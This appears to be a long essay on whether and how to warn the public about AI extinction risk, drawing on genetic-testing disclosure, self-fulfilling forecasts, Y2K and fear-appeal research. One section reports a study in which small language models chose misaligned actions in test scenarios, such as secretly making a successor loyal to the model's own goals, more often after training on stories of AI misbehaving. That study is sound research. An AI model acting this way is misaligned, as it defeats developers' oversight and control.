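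| Measure (possible scores) | Told | Not told | Carriers minus not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–63) | 4.5 | 4.4 | +0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) |
| Depression (0–60) | 8.8 | 8.7 | +0.1 (−1.9 to 2.2) |
| Distress about the test (0–75) | 6.9 | 7.5 | +1.4 (−1.7 to 4.4) |

The last column, which shows the carriers' results, is the most relevant to warnings. More than half of the people in the "told" group got good news, and their relief could have hidden the carriers' distress in the average, whereas a forecast of extinction is good news for no one. The carriers' results are nearly as reassuring as the whole group's, because every range in the column excludes the five-point difference that the researchers treated as clinically meaningful. At six weeks, however, carriers scored 2.7 points higher for distress about the test than people who had learned nothing, and the true gap could have been more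 than five points.

Withholding the information also had a drawback. Eight of the 51 people who did not get their results (16%) withdrew from the study, compared with 6 of the 111 who got theirs (5%), and some of those not told said they were dissatisfied. This is a small piece of evidence for Clarke's side, though all of them had volunteered for a study of genetic testing and many had presumably hoped to learn their result.

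The volunteers were also likely to cope well with bad news. They had about 17 years of education on average, nearly all were white, and the researchers had turned away people with severe anxiety or depression. Each had met a genetic counsellor. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that in later trials shorter counselling was as safe, but that researchers could not rule out that carriers fared worse when told by telephone. The evidence is also narrow, since *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* found 14 relevant studies, all American, and 11 of them used data from REVEAL.

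REVEAL took place between 2000 and 2003, and its result would be harder to get in the same form today because APOE information has become medically useful to some patients. *CONNECT 4 APOE* (Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues, 2025) notes that APOE testing is now common for patients considering new Alzheimer's drugs, because carriers have a higher risk of side effects.

### The right not to know

Many people at risk of Huntington's would rather live with the uncertainty, and nobody can unlearn a test result. Defenders of a right not to know argue that respecting people's choices includes respecting the choice not to find out. On their view, Clarke could demand the truth about an asteroid and his neighbour could still ask not to be told.

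One person's right to know can conflict with another's right not to know, even inside a clinic. If a young man whose maternal grandfather had Huntington's tests positive, his mother learns that she almost certainly carries the mutation, although she may have decided not to find out. A public warning makes the conflict much worse, because the speaker can't ask each listener first. A patient can know what kind of news a genetic test might bring and still decline to hear it, but asking people whether they want to hear that AI might kill everyone already tells them.

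Clinics also have protections that public warnings lack. Guidelines for Huntington's testing recommend counselling and generally exclude anyone under 18, while a frightening post can reach a ten-year-old who is alone. Counsellors can also look out for patients with a history of depression, which the author of a post can't do. Even if only one person in 100,000 had a breakdown because of a warning, that would be 1,000 people if the warning reached 100 million.

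A warning about AI is less useful to the person who hears it than a Huntington's test result. A laboratory can measure the Huntington's mutation, but no test can show whether AI will kill her. She hears an opinion that other experts dispute, and an honest speaker must tell her so. She can also do less to prepare. A carrier of Huntington's can save money for his children or arrange for someone to look after them, but neither would help if everyone died together.

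These differences are good reasons to care about how and where people give warnings, but they don't justify general silence. A person who avoids a Huntington's test is mostly deciding about her own life and family. Whether companies should build superintelligence is a decision for everyone, and citizens can't take part in it if others keep the danger out of public discussion to spare people who would rather not hear about it. Those who give warnings can still accommodate these people to some extent, for example by keeping graphic descriptions of extinction out of school materials.

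### Distress and changed plans after AI warnings

Some warnings about AI come close to telling people how to live. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yudkowsky in 2023 for advice for young people, Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long future. Some listeners may well have stopped saving, left university or decided against having children in response.

The evidence that this has happened is much weaker than the evidence from genetic testing and consists largely of individual stories. Wong reported in *The Atlantic* that Soares does not pay into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. In an online discussion, a software engineer who put the chance of doom at about 90% within 20 years said they were too depressed to take another job as stressful as their last, though they doubted that this was a rational response. Another participant, who put the chance at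 5% within 15 years, did not think that high enough to cash out a retirement fund.

These stories fit the idea that confident pessimists change their plans and others mostly do not, but they are weak evidence of what warnings cause. Soares gives warnings for a living, and he formed his beliefs through years of work on the subject. The engineer's depression may have come from the job, or may have made the bleak forecasts more convincing. People who are already anxious may seek out such forecasts.

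A survey that asked people whether AI had made them anxious, or had changed their minds about college or children, would run into the same difficulty. A student who drops out because AI may take the jobs their degree leads to is responding to a forecast about work, not extinction. People can also misjudge why they feel bad. In REVEAL, anxiety before the genetic test strongly predicted anxiety after it. Thirteen participants scored badly enough to need a safety interview, and all blamed things like illness in the family or stress at work. Without a comparison group, a researcher might easily have blamed the test.

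Better evidence would come from measuring the same people's choices about savings, study and parenthood before and after a prominent warning, and comparing them with similar people who missed it. Until someone does that, the size of the effect will remain largely unknown. Critics can't show that warnings have seriously harmed many people, though REVEAL doesn't prove that they haven't.

### Soares's case for plain speech

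In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who believe in the danger should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. By courage he means naming what one thinks is the real problem, which a speaker can do politely. For someone who believes it, he gives "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" as a good example. He objects when someone who fears superintelligence talks to officials only about terrorists with bioweapons, or when someone who thinks the risk is substantial says it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small.

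Part of Soares's argument is about honesty. An adviser who expects everyone to die, but tells a senator only about bioweapons, may say nothing false, yet the senator leaves with the wrong idea of what the adviser thinks. Soares describes a dinner at which the people he had urged to speak their minds suggested only that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official they were talking to replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

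Soares also claims that plain speech works better. He thinks listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of a belief, and treat it as shameful. His main evidence is the advance praise for his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. Endorsements from a handful of people show that a blunt message doesn't repel everyone, but they don't show that it persuades a legislature.

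Soares admits that his other example can support opposite conclusions. SB 1047 was a California bill that, by his description, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that a milder version might have survived, but Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports.

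One reader who replied to the post agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but said this was advice on how to share them and did not show that people always should. The same reader did not believe that everyone would die, and thought a person could be just as plain about a more moderate view. Another warned against treating a disputed belief as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to claim more certainty than they had. On that reading, his rule means that someone who puts the risk at 5% should say 5%, and that an optimist should be equally frank.

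The rule applies to the companies too. Soares imagines a developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares calls the statement courageous, if the developer means it, and the action perhaps a bit cowardly. The public would know what the developer was doing and how dangerous he thought it was, but they still would not have consented to it.

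## Forecasts that change their own outcome

People who hear a forecast about human affairs may act on it, and their actions can change whether it comes true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) contrasted such forecasts with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. AI warnings are forecasts about human affairs, because nobody will build a superintelligence unless companies, investors and governments decide to, and all of them can hear the warnings.

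### How the feedback works

Merton imagines a bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings, and others see the queue and join it. The bank has not kept all its deposits in cash, so it runs out of money, and within two days the rumour is true. In another of Merton's examples, a student who is convinced he will fail spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails. In a third, two nations that both think war is inevitable respond to each other's moves by acquiring more weapons until they fight.

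A self-fulfilling forecast helps to bring about what it predicts. Merton used the term only for beliefs that were false at the start, but a forecast with some truth in it can also fulfil itself. For example, a prediction that a shaky bank will fail can cause it to fail. A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Merton mentions self-defeating forecasts only in a footnote, where he calls them "suicidal" prophecies.

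Two invented examples show why this makes forecasting difficult. In the first, engineers think a dam has a 40% chance of failing this winter if the town leaves it alone and a 5% chance if the town repairs it. The town will pay for repairs only if the engineers publish a figure above 20%. In the second, a bank has a 2% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic, and they will panic if an analyst publishes a figure above 10%.

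| Published chance of failure | What people do | True chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, 40% | Repair it | 5% |
| Dam, 5% | Nothing | 40% |
| Bank, 2% | Leave their money in | 2% |
| Bank, 95% | Withdraw it | 95% |

Any figure the engineers publish will be wrong, because a figure above 20% makes the town repair the dam, which cuts the true chance to 5%, while a lower one leaves it at 40%. The bank's analyst has the opposite problem, because 2% and 95% would both turn out to be correct. If he publishes 95%, his forecast will ruin a sound bank, and he will still look like an excellent forecaster. Merton calls this a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right from the beginning.

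The engineers can avoid this problem by publishing both their figures, 40% without repairs and 5% with them, because both stay true whatever the town does. Conditional forecasts would not help the bank much. Depositors who read that the bank will almost certainly fail if other people panic have a good reason to withdraw their money first. A conditional warning can therefore be accurate and still do harm, especially when each listener gains by acting before the others.

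### Jonas and Anders in defence of alarm

If the town repairs the dam and the dam holds, somebody will complain that the repairs wasted money. The philosopher Hans Jonas argues that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it is deeply unfair to mock them when it doesn't arrive. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he writes in a passage of *The Imperative of Responsibility* that Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. The word "may" matters, since some alarmists are wrong simply because there was never any danger.

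Jonas's friend Günther Anders, who wrote about the catastrophes of the twentieth century, made a similar point by retelling the story of Noah. His Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning his child or wife may do. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow," and explains that he is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do so after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to his home and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false," and a roofer soon joins them.

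In Dupuy's version of the parable, Noah warns the crowd about the flood but offers no remedy and does not ask anyone to build anything. The carpenter offers to help because he finally believes what Noah has been saying for years. People who defend AI warnings as a way to create the will to find a remedy hope for the same response. But the carpenter already knows how to work with wood, and Noah already has a plan, whereas someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone still doesn't know how to solve alignment. The parable better fits a blocked remedy, such as a treaty, because politicians know how to negotiate one.

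### Must people think a disaster is fated before they will act?

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory on this parable. He thinks people fail to prevent catastrophes because they do not believe what they know. Scientists had publicly warned of the dangers of global warming more than a quarter of a century before he wrote, with little effect. *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* also cites the philosopher Henri Bergson's recollection that before August 1914 a European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

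Dupuy blames the way people picture time. They imagine the future as a tree with catastrophe on some branches and safety on others, so the catastrophe does not feel real to them. He proposes that they think of the future as fixed, like the past, and imagine looking back on the catastrophe as something that was bound to happen. He calls this enlightened doomsaying.

Dupuy himself raises an obvious objection to calling a disaster fated. If nothing can stop the disaster, there is no reason to act, and if people can avert it, calling it fated is false. He compares the doomsayer to a judge who kills people because they are destined to commit crimes. Since the dead commit no crimes, the judge's predictions are all false.

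Dupuy's answer is to add the words "barring an accident". He says the warner should describe a future so repulsive and credible that people will act to block it, barring an accident. That leaves a small probability, which he writes as ε, that their efforts fail and the catastrophe happens. He thinks prevention depends on this remaining danger, because if ε were zero, there would be no future catastrophe to frighten people and they would stop trying.

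Part of this is right, and it doesn't require a new theory of time. Suppose the town in the dam example responds gradually instead of all at once. The chance of failure is still 40% without repairs, but each percentage point in the published forecast now prompts enough work to lower the true chance by three points. If the engineers publish 10%, the town's repairs lower the chance by 30 points, from 40% to 10%, and the forecast is correct. A forecast of zero could never be correct, because the town would do nothing and the chance would stay at 40%. Some danger has to remain, or people have no reason to keep working. This is an argument for telling the town "10%", but not for saying that the dam is doomed.

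Dupuy's full theory is more elaborate. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a paper from the philosophy department of Middle East Technical University in Ankara, explains that he wants people to fix their minds on a date after the catastrophe, by which it will "necessarily" have happened. Treating the catastrophe itself as the fixed point would make it both fated and not fated, and might persuade people that nothing they did mattered. In Dupuy's system, the statement that the catastrophe will have happened by that date can be true today and become false if the date arrives without one. The paper accepts that this is logically consistent, but the statement seems unlikely to persuade anyone who would not be moved by an ordinary warning. A listener who understands that it may become false also understands that the catastrophe is avoidable, and so is again thinking of the future as a tree of branching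 possibilities.

*Diabolical Diagramming* also reports Dupuy's view that a theory of time for this purpose should be "not true, but useful". That makes his advice hard to combine with honesty. Engineers who believe the chance of collapse is 40% but tell the town it is certain are misleading residents for their own good. Sommer's officials would be doing much the same if they gave a slanted account of an uncertain asteroid impact. Both would break Soares's rule that speakers should state their real beliefs.

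The main objection the paper itself raises is that some powerful people gain from the present course. Dupuy says people must coordinate around a shared picture of the future, but fossil fuel companies have little reason to share it. The paper retells a story by the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. They spent much of the time asking how to keep control of their guards after society collapsed, and one was building a bunker. The men took catastrophe very seriously and responded by planning an escape. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that making disaster feel real does not by itself make people want to prevent it.

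Dupuy also mentions an English researcher who looked at many examples and concluded that communities recognise a risk to the extent that they think solutions exist. This seems to count against him. If the researcher is right, a warner who makes doom sound more certain and offers no way out will make people less likely to believe the warning. Forlini's complaint about Coxon would then be stronger than she made it, because naming a remedy would help people accept that the danger exists.

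Dupuy is probably right that people find it hard to believe in disasters that have never happened. But people can warn emphatically without claiming that the future is fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the disaster conditional on someone building a superintelligence. They may be wrong to be nearly certain about what a superintelligence would do, but they can be nearly certain of that and still consistently ask people to act.

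### The year 2000 problem

God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, and Jonah runs away. In Dupuy's unusual reading of the story, he runs because he foresees that the people will repent, God will spare them, and he will look like a false prophet. Many people who warned about the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem ended up in the position Jonah feared.

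In the 1970s and 1980s programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate. Experts also feared that microchips embedded in equipment such as aircraft and lifts might fail. Governments and companies in the United States spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about US$300 billion in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* to nearly £400 billion, roughly twice as much, in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000).

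Very little happened on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee counted hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double-billing by credit card companies and trouble with a spy satellite, but none caused serious disruption. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* argued that some of the failures would have been big news in any other week, and seemed trivial only because people expected an apocalypse. Many people concluded that the warnings had been hype.

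Those who had called for repairs could reply that the repairs had prevented the failures. The best check is to look at countries that made few repairs. Russia, Italy and South Korea were reputed to have done much less than the United States or Britain, and they had little more trouble. This looks like strong evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, but the countries differed in other ways. The CFO pointed out that Russia and the developing countries depended less on computers and had more practice in coping with failures. The Senate committee, which admitted to being somewhat surprised, added that countries that started late could copy methods others had worked out, and that many had turned their computers' clocks back. It also thought that outsiders had underestimated how much repair work went on in the last two months of 1999.

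None of this explains the failed forecast about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the end of 1999, analysts used test results to predict a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs probably explain little of the difference. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that most chips with a date problem could not be fixed without scrapping the device, and that hardly any devices needed the date for anything critical. The original forecast therefore seems to have been wrong from the start, so its failure was not to anyone's merit in Jonas's sense.

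The software repairs in large organisations are easier to defend, because programmers found and fixed real faults. People still disagree about how bad things would have been without this work, and the main witnesses were not neutral. The Senate committee judged the spending justified, but one of its goals had been to make people more aware of the problem. It also relied on what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. Their testimony is a fair defence of the decision to spend, but it does not show that all the spending was needed. Quiggin, an economist, had argued beforehand that most organisations should wait and fix faults as they appeared. He writes that after the date passed everyone claimed victory, including a few believers in total collapse who said it had happened and the authorities were hiding it. Twenty-five years later, he says, there is almost no serious peer-reviewed research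 on the costs and benefits.

### Why success and error look alike

After a large effort at prevention, the absence of a disaster is hardly any evidence against the warning. In a hypothetical example, a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, disaster follows 80% of the time when nobody prepares and 10% of the time when people do. If it isn't real, disaster never follows. If nobody prepared and no disaster happened, the chance that the danger was real drops to about 17%, because a real danger would probably have caused one. If people did prepare, it drops only to about 47%.

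The absence of a predicted catastrophe is no evidence for the warning either, though people often treat it as evidence. Anyone whose predicted catastrophe didn't happen can say that people listened just in time. This is Jonas's defence, and a crank can use it as easily as a good engineer. To justify using it, a warner should be able to say who acted on the warning, what they changed, and what happened in places where nobody acted. The programmers who repaired pension systems can answer at least the first two of these. If an AI forecaster predicts disaster by a certain year and it doesn't happen, they could use Jonas's defence only by pointing to something that developers or governments did differently.

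If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any list of past extinction warnings contains only false alarms and dangers that have not yet arrived. This makes the list a poorer guide to the next warning than a weather forecaster's record is to their next forecast. Listeners may still hold the false alarms against the next person who warns of extinction.

Fear of Y2K could also have been self-fulfilling, like the run on Merton's bank. The final report of the UN-backed Y2K centre (USInfo, 2000) warned that frightened people might have hoarded medicines and other scarce goods and so caused the hardship they feared. The Senate committee credited Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, with preventing stockpiling by explaining how well prepared American industry was. This suggests that the public needed to hear both that the faults were serious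 enough to repair and that the repairs were going well. People who warn about AI without a remedy can tell the public only that the problem is serious.

### Did warnings help to start the race?

One of the most serious charges against the early AI warnings is that they drew people into the race by making some rich and ambitious listeners want to build superintelligence themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point in a February 2023 Twitter post, writing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

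Yudkowsky and Soares give a different account in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that they spoke to Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also spoke to Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, before he joined OpenAI, and advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

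Both accounts can be true. Altman had taken in the warning, since he wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If Yudkowsky and Soares remember the conversations correctly, he and Musk also heard the simplest available remedy, the advice not to start the company, and rejected it even though they accepted the forecast. This counts against the view that a warning only needs a remedy attached to be safe, because listeners can choose which part to act on.

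It is hard to say how much difference the warnings made. Altman was partly teasing a critic in his post, and founders of AI companies have reasons to describe their work as a response to a great danger. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest in showing that they opposed the companies from the beginning. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and neural networks were already becoming profitable, so somebody would very likely have built large AI systems anyway. The warnings may have affected who built them and how soon. A difference of a few years would matter a great deal to someone who thinks alignment research needs as much time as possible.

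### "It is happening anyway"

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman set out the reasoning that can lead people who fear a technology to build it. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

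The argument can look convincing in numbers. A founder thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not he takes part, and a 50% chance that it will then end in catastrophe. If he stays out, the overall risk is 45%. If he joins, he has an even chance of being first, and he believes his company would be careful enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 40%. The overall risk becomes

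0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 40.5%.

So joining seems to make the world safer by 4.5 percentage points. But this calculation leaves out how his rivals react to a new competitor. If everyone hurries and spends less time on safety, and this adds ten points to the chance of catastrophe whoever wins, the overall risk rises to 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5%. Joining would then make the world more dangerous by 4.5 points. These figures are invented, but the founder's real ones are guesses too, and he is strongly tempted to assume that he will be the careful one.

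The belief that someone will build superintelligence can also be self-fulfilling, like the belief that a war is inevitable. A founder who thinks it is happening anyway starts a company, and the next founder can point to that company as evidence. Coxon's account of why Anthropic is racing fits this pattern. Merton thought that such a cycle breaks only when people question the belief that started it, and he warned that telling them the truth is rarely enough. For AI, breaking the cycle would mean giving each developer good reason to think the others will stop too.

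Someone who warns that superintelligence is coming soon, without offering any way to prevent it, supports the first step of the founder's argument. They would do less harm by saying that it will come if people continue to build it, and that people could still decide to stop.

### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous?

A newer worry is that AI systems learn from the warnings. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including science fiction about murderous robots and technical papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. A model that is told it is an AI might then behave the way AIs usually do in that text.

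Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The versions differed in what they had read about AI:

- an unfiltered version, trained on ordinary web text
- a filtered version, from whose training data the researchers removed most discussion of AI, replacing it with other text
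- a version with extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly
- a version with about as many extra documents in which AIs face the same kinds of situation and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, had written these from books, blog posts and interviews about AI safety. In one, inspired by the scenario "AI 2027", the model is designing its successor and must make it either loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions. The researchers used the second set to test whether the effect carried over to other topics.

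| What the model had read | Topics in the extra documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The results give the worry some support. Removing discussion of AI made the models choose the bad action less often, and adding bad examples made them choose it somewhat more often. But the filter removed most text about AI, including neutral text, so the experiment does not show that warnings in particular were responsible. The increase from 45% to 51% is small given that the researchers wrote an average of nearly 2,800 bad examples for each question in the first set, and it did not carry over to other topics. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

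Before releasing their models, commercial developers train them further to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four versions a simple form of this later training, the one trained on extra bad examples chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered one. They suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But adding bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training left some models worse after the later training, so the order seems to matter. The benefit of good examples lasted better. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

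Choosing between two written answers is also very different from sabotaging a real company, and these models were too weak for the researchers to test behavior like that. Nobody yet knows whether the effect grows or shrinks in models hundreds of times larger.

The good examples are the most useful part of the study for people deciding whether to publish a warning. Many of them described an AI that considered deceiving people or seizing power and then decided against it, so the models became safer while training on text about the dangers that warnings describe. Adding such stories also worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the stories only near the end of the first stage of training. If the result holds for larger models, developers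 could counteract the effect of frightening text, and nobody would have to stop writing it to keep models safe.

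## When frightening messages lead to action and when to avoidance

Psychologists have studied how people respond to frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in experiments with messages about health. In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published the extended parallel process model, a theory meant to explain why the same warning leaflet can lead one smoker to quit and another to throw it away.

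### Witte's model

In the model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems large, she becomes frightened and then judges whether she can do anything about it. This judgement depends on both response efficacy and self-efficacy. A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect her lungs (response efficacy) but doubt that she could quit (self-efficacy).

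If the listener is confident on both counts, she acts against the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 study of college students, cites seeking information and deciding to get vaccinated as examples. If she doubts either, she tries to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely, which eases their fear but leaves them as likely to crash as before.

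A forecast that AI will kill everyone describes the worst possible harm and includes the listener among the victims. If it offers no remedy, she has no way to act on her fear. The model therefore predicts that a listener who finds the warning convincing will either look for reasons to dismiss it or stop reading about AI.

The strength of this prediction depends on what the warner says about remedies. When a message doesn't say whether an action would work, Witte thought that people fall back on "past experiences and prior beliefs". Most people already believe that giving up cigarettes is good for them, so a leaflet about lung cancer can leave this out. Few people have any prior belief about what would stop a superintelligence, and a warner who says that nothing can stop it weakens whatever hope the listener had. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in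 Fear Appeals*, call this kind of statement negative efficacy information. They thought it might lead people to do less than if they had heard nothing.

### What happens when a message leaves out the remedy

Several teams have tested these ideas with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. They usually report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of 0.3 is fairly small. It means that about 62% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

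Witte and Mike Allen tested Witte's model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) and found that strongly frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also made people feel able to act. Strongly frightening messages that did little to make people feel able to act produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance. Bigsby and Albarracín converted the earlier results to the *d* scale. Statements that the recommended action would work were associated with an effect of 0.34 on intentions (24 comparisons) and 0.26 on behaviour (12 comparisons). Statements that people were capable of the action had almost the same effects, 0.35 on intentions (21 comparisons) and 0.25 on behaviour (11 comparisons).

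Later researchers had far more experiments to work with. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) sets out a strong version of the prediction, in which a frightening message without an efficacy statement backfires, and a weak version, in which it works less well. The table shows its results beside those of Bigsby and Albarracín, who looked only at intentions and behaviour.

| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Bigsby and Albarracín |
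|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 248 | 158 |
| People | 27,372 | 19,736 |
| Average effect of frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Message included no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Message cast doubt on the remedy | not separated | 0.23 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a statement as an efficacy statement if it said that the action works, that people can do it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín's figures in the table are for statements about whether the action works. In both meta-analyses, messages without such a statement had about half the effect of messages with one, but they still moved people in the intended direction. These results are consistent with the weak version of the prediction but contradict the strong version.

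The agreement between the two is less impressive than it looks. Albarracín is an author of both, and she and Bigsby started from the earlier list of experiments and added only 15 comparisons. Also, only 15 of the 84 papers they used compared the same message with and without an efficacy statement. The rest of the contrast comes from comparing different studies, whose messages differed in other ways too.

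A larger problem with applying these results to AI is that the messages studied had a remedy even when they left out the evidence for it. This is because Bigsby and Albarracín define a fear appeal as a message about a threat that will befall people who do not do what it recommends. For example, a leaflet telling people to get a tetanus vaccine would count as having no efficacy statement if it did not say that the vaccine works, but most readers would assume that it does.

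Readers' existing belief in a remedy could matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the readers of a leaflet already believe in the vaccine, and the leaflet has an effect of 0.42 on them. The other half do not believe in it, and the leaflet has no effect on them. The average is 0.21, exactly what Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements, even though half the audience did nothing, as Witte's model predicts. Far fewer readers of a warning about superintelligence would already believe in a remedy, and the arts reporter who asked Forlini what to do about the apocalypse would be in the group that does nothing.

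In 17 comparisons, the message cast doubt on its own remedy, which makes it closer to a fatalistic warning. Bigsby and Albarracín found no sign that these messages backfired on average, but the doubt was often mild. In an experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter, one text said, correctly, that people could catch HIV even while using a condom, but condoms were still worth using. With this text, a more frightening version slightly lowered people's intentions to protect themselves (−0.19). When the text said that condoms prevent infection, the more frightening version raised them a good deal (0.76). Witte would expect this result, but each comparison had only 30 people. An experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, with 40 people in each comparison, found the opposite pattern, with the largest effect of all (1.42) for the message that had no efficacy statement.

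None of this rules out avoidance, because the outcomes measured can miss it. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and Bigsby and Albarracín measured only the last two. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet, stops thinking about cancer and goes on smoking has responded defensively. But her behaviour hasn't changed, so she would pull the average effect towards zero, not below it. Only 71 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people were.

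### How frightening a warning should be

Older theories predicted that a very frightening message would work less well than a moderately frightening one, because people would turn away from it. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with 21 samples from experiments that used at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones, with a difference of −0.05. The plausible range was −0.34 to 0.24, so either could still have a modest advantage.

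This evidence gives no reason to expect that "AI will kill everyone" will persuade more people than "AI could do enormous harm", or drive more people away, just because it is more frightening. Soares's argument that speakers should say what they believe doesn't depend on how fear affects listeners. But his further claim that blunt warnings work better would have to rest on something other than the greater fear they cause, such as listeners' respect for candour.

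The action a message recommends also seems to matter. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for messages recommending one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 for those recommending repeated actions, such as exercising. ControlAI asks visitors to write to their lawmakers, which is at least the easier, one-time kind of action.

ControlAI also reassures visitors that writing is quick, but Bigsby and Albarracín give some reason to think this is less useful than telling them that writing works. Telling people that an action would work made frightening messages more effective, but telling them they could do it made no detectable difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without). If this holds for politics, campaigners should spend less time explaining that emailing is easy and more time showing that emails have changed votes. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*,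 an earlier review of six meta-analyses, concluded nearly the opposite, that self-efficacy (people's belief that they can do what is recommended) is especially important. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of statement separately, so nobody can be confident which matters more.

### Why some researchers think fear appeals fail

Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a more sceptical conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis. They counted only what people did, not what they thought or intended, and tested whether the effect of frightening messages depended on efficacy. Efficacy was high when people had reason to think both that the action would work and that they could do it, and low when either was missing. Very few experiments met their conditions. Bigsby and Albarracín report that across eight of them the average effect on behaviour was 0.11, which could easily have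 been chance. Across six, frightening messages did better by 0.31 when efficacy was high than when it was low. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as having found negative effects.

The two teams disagree largely because they measured different outcomes. A reader can change her attitude to smoking in five minutes, but quitting means not smoking for years. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only how serious a danger was improved attitudes and intentions but may have had no effect on behaviour.

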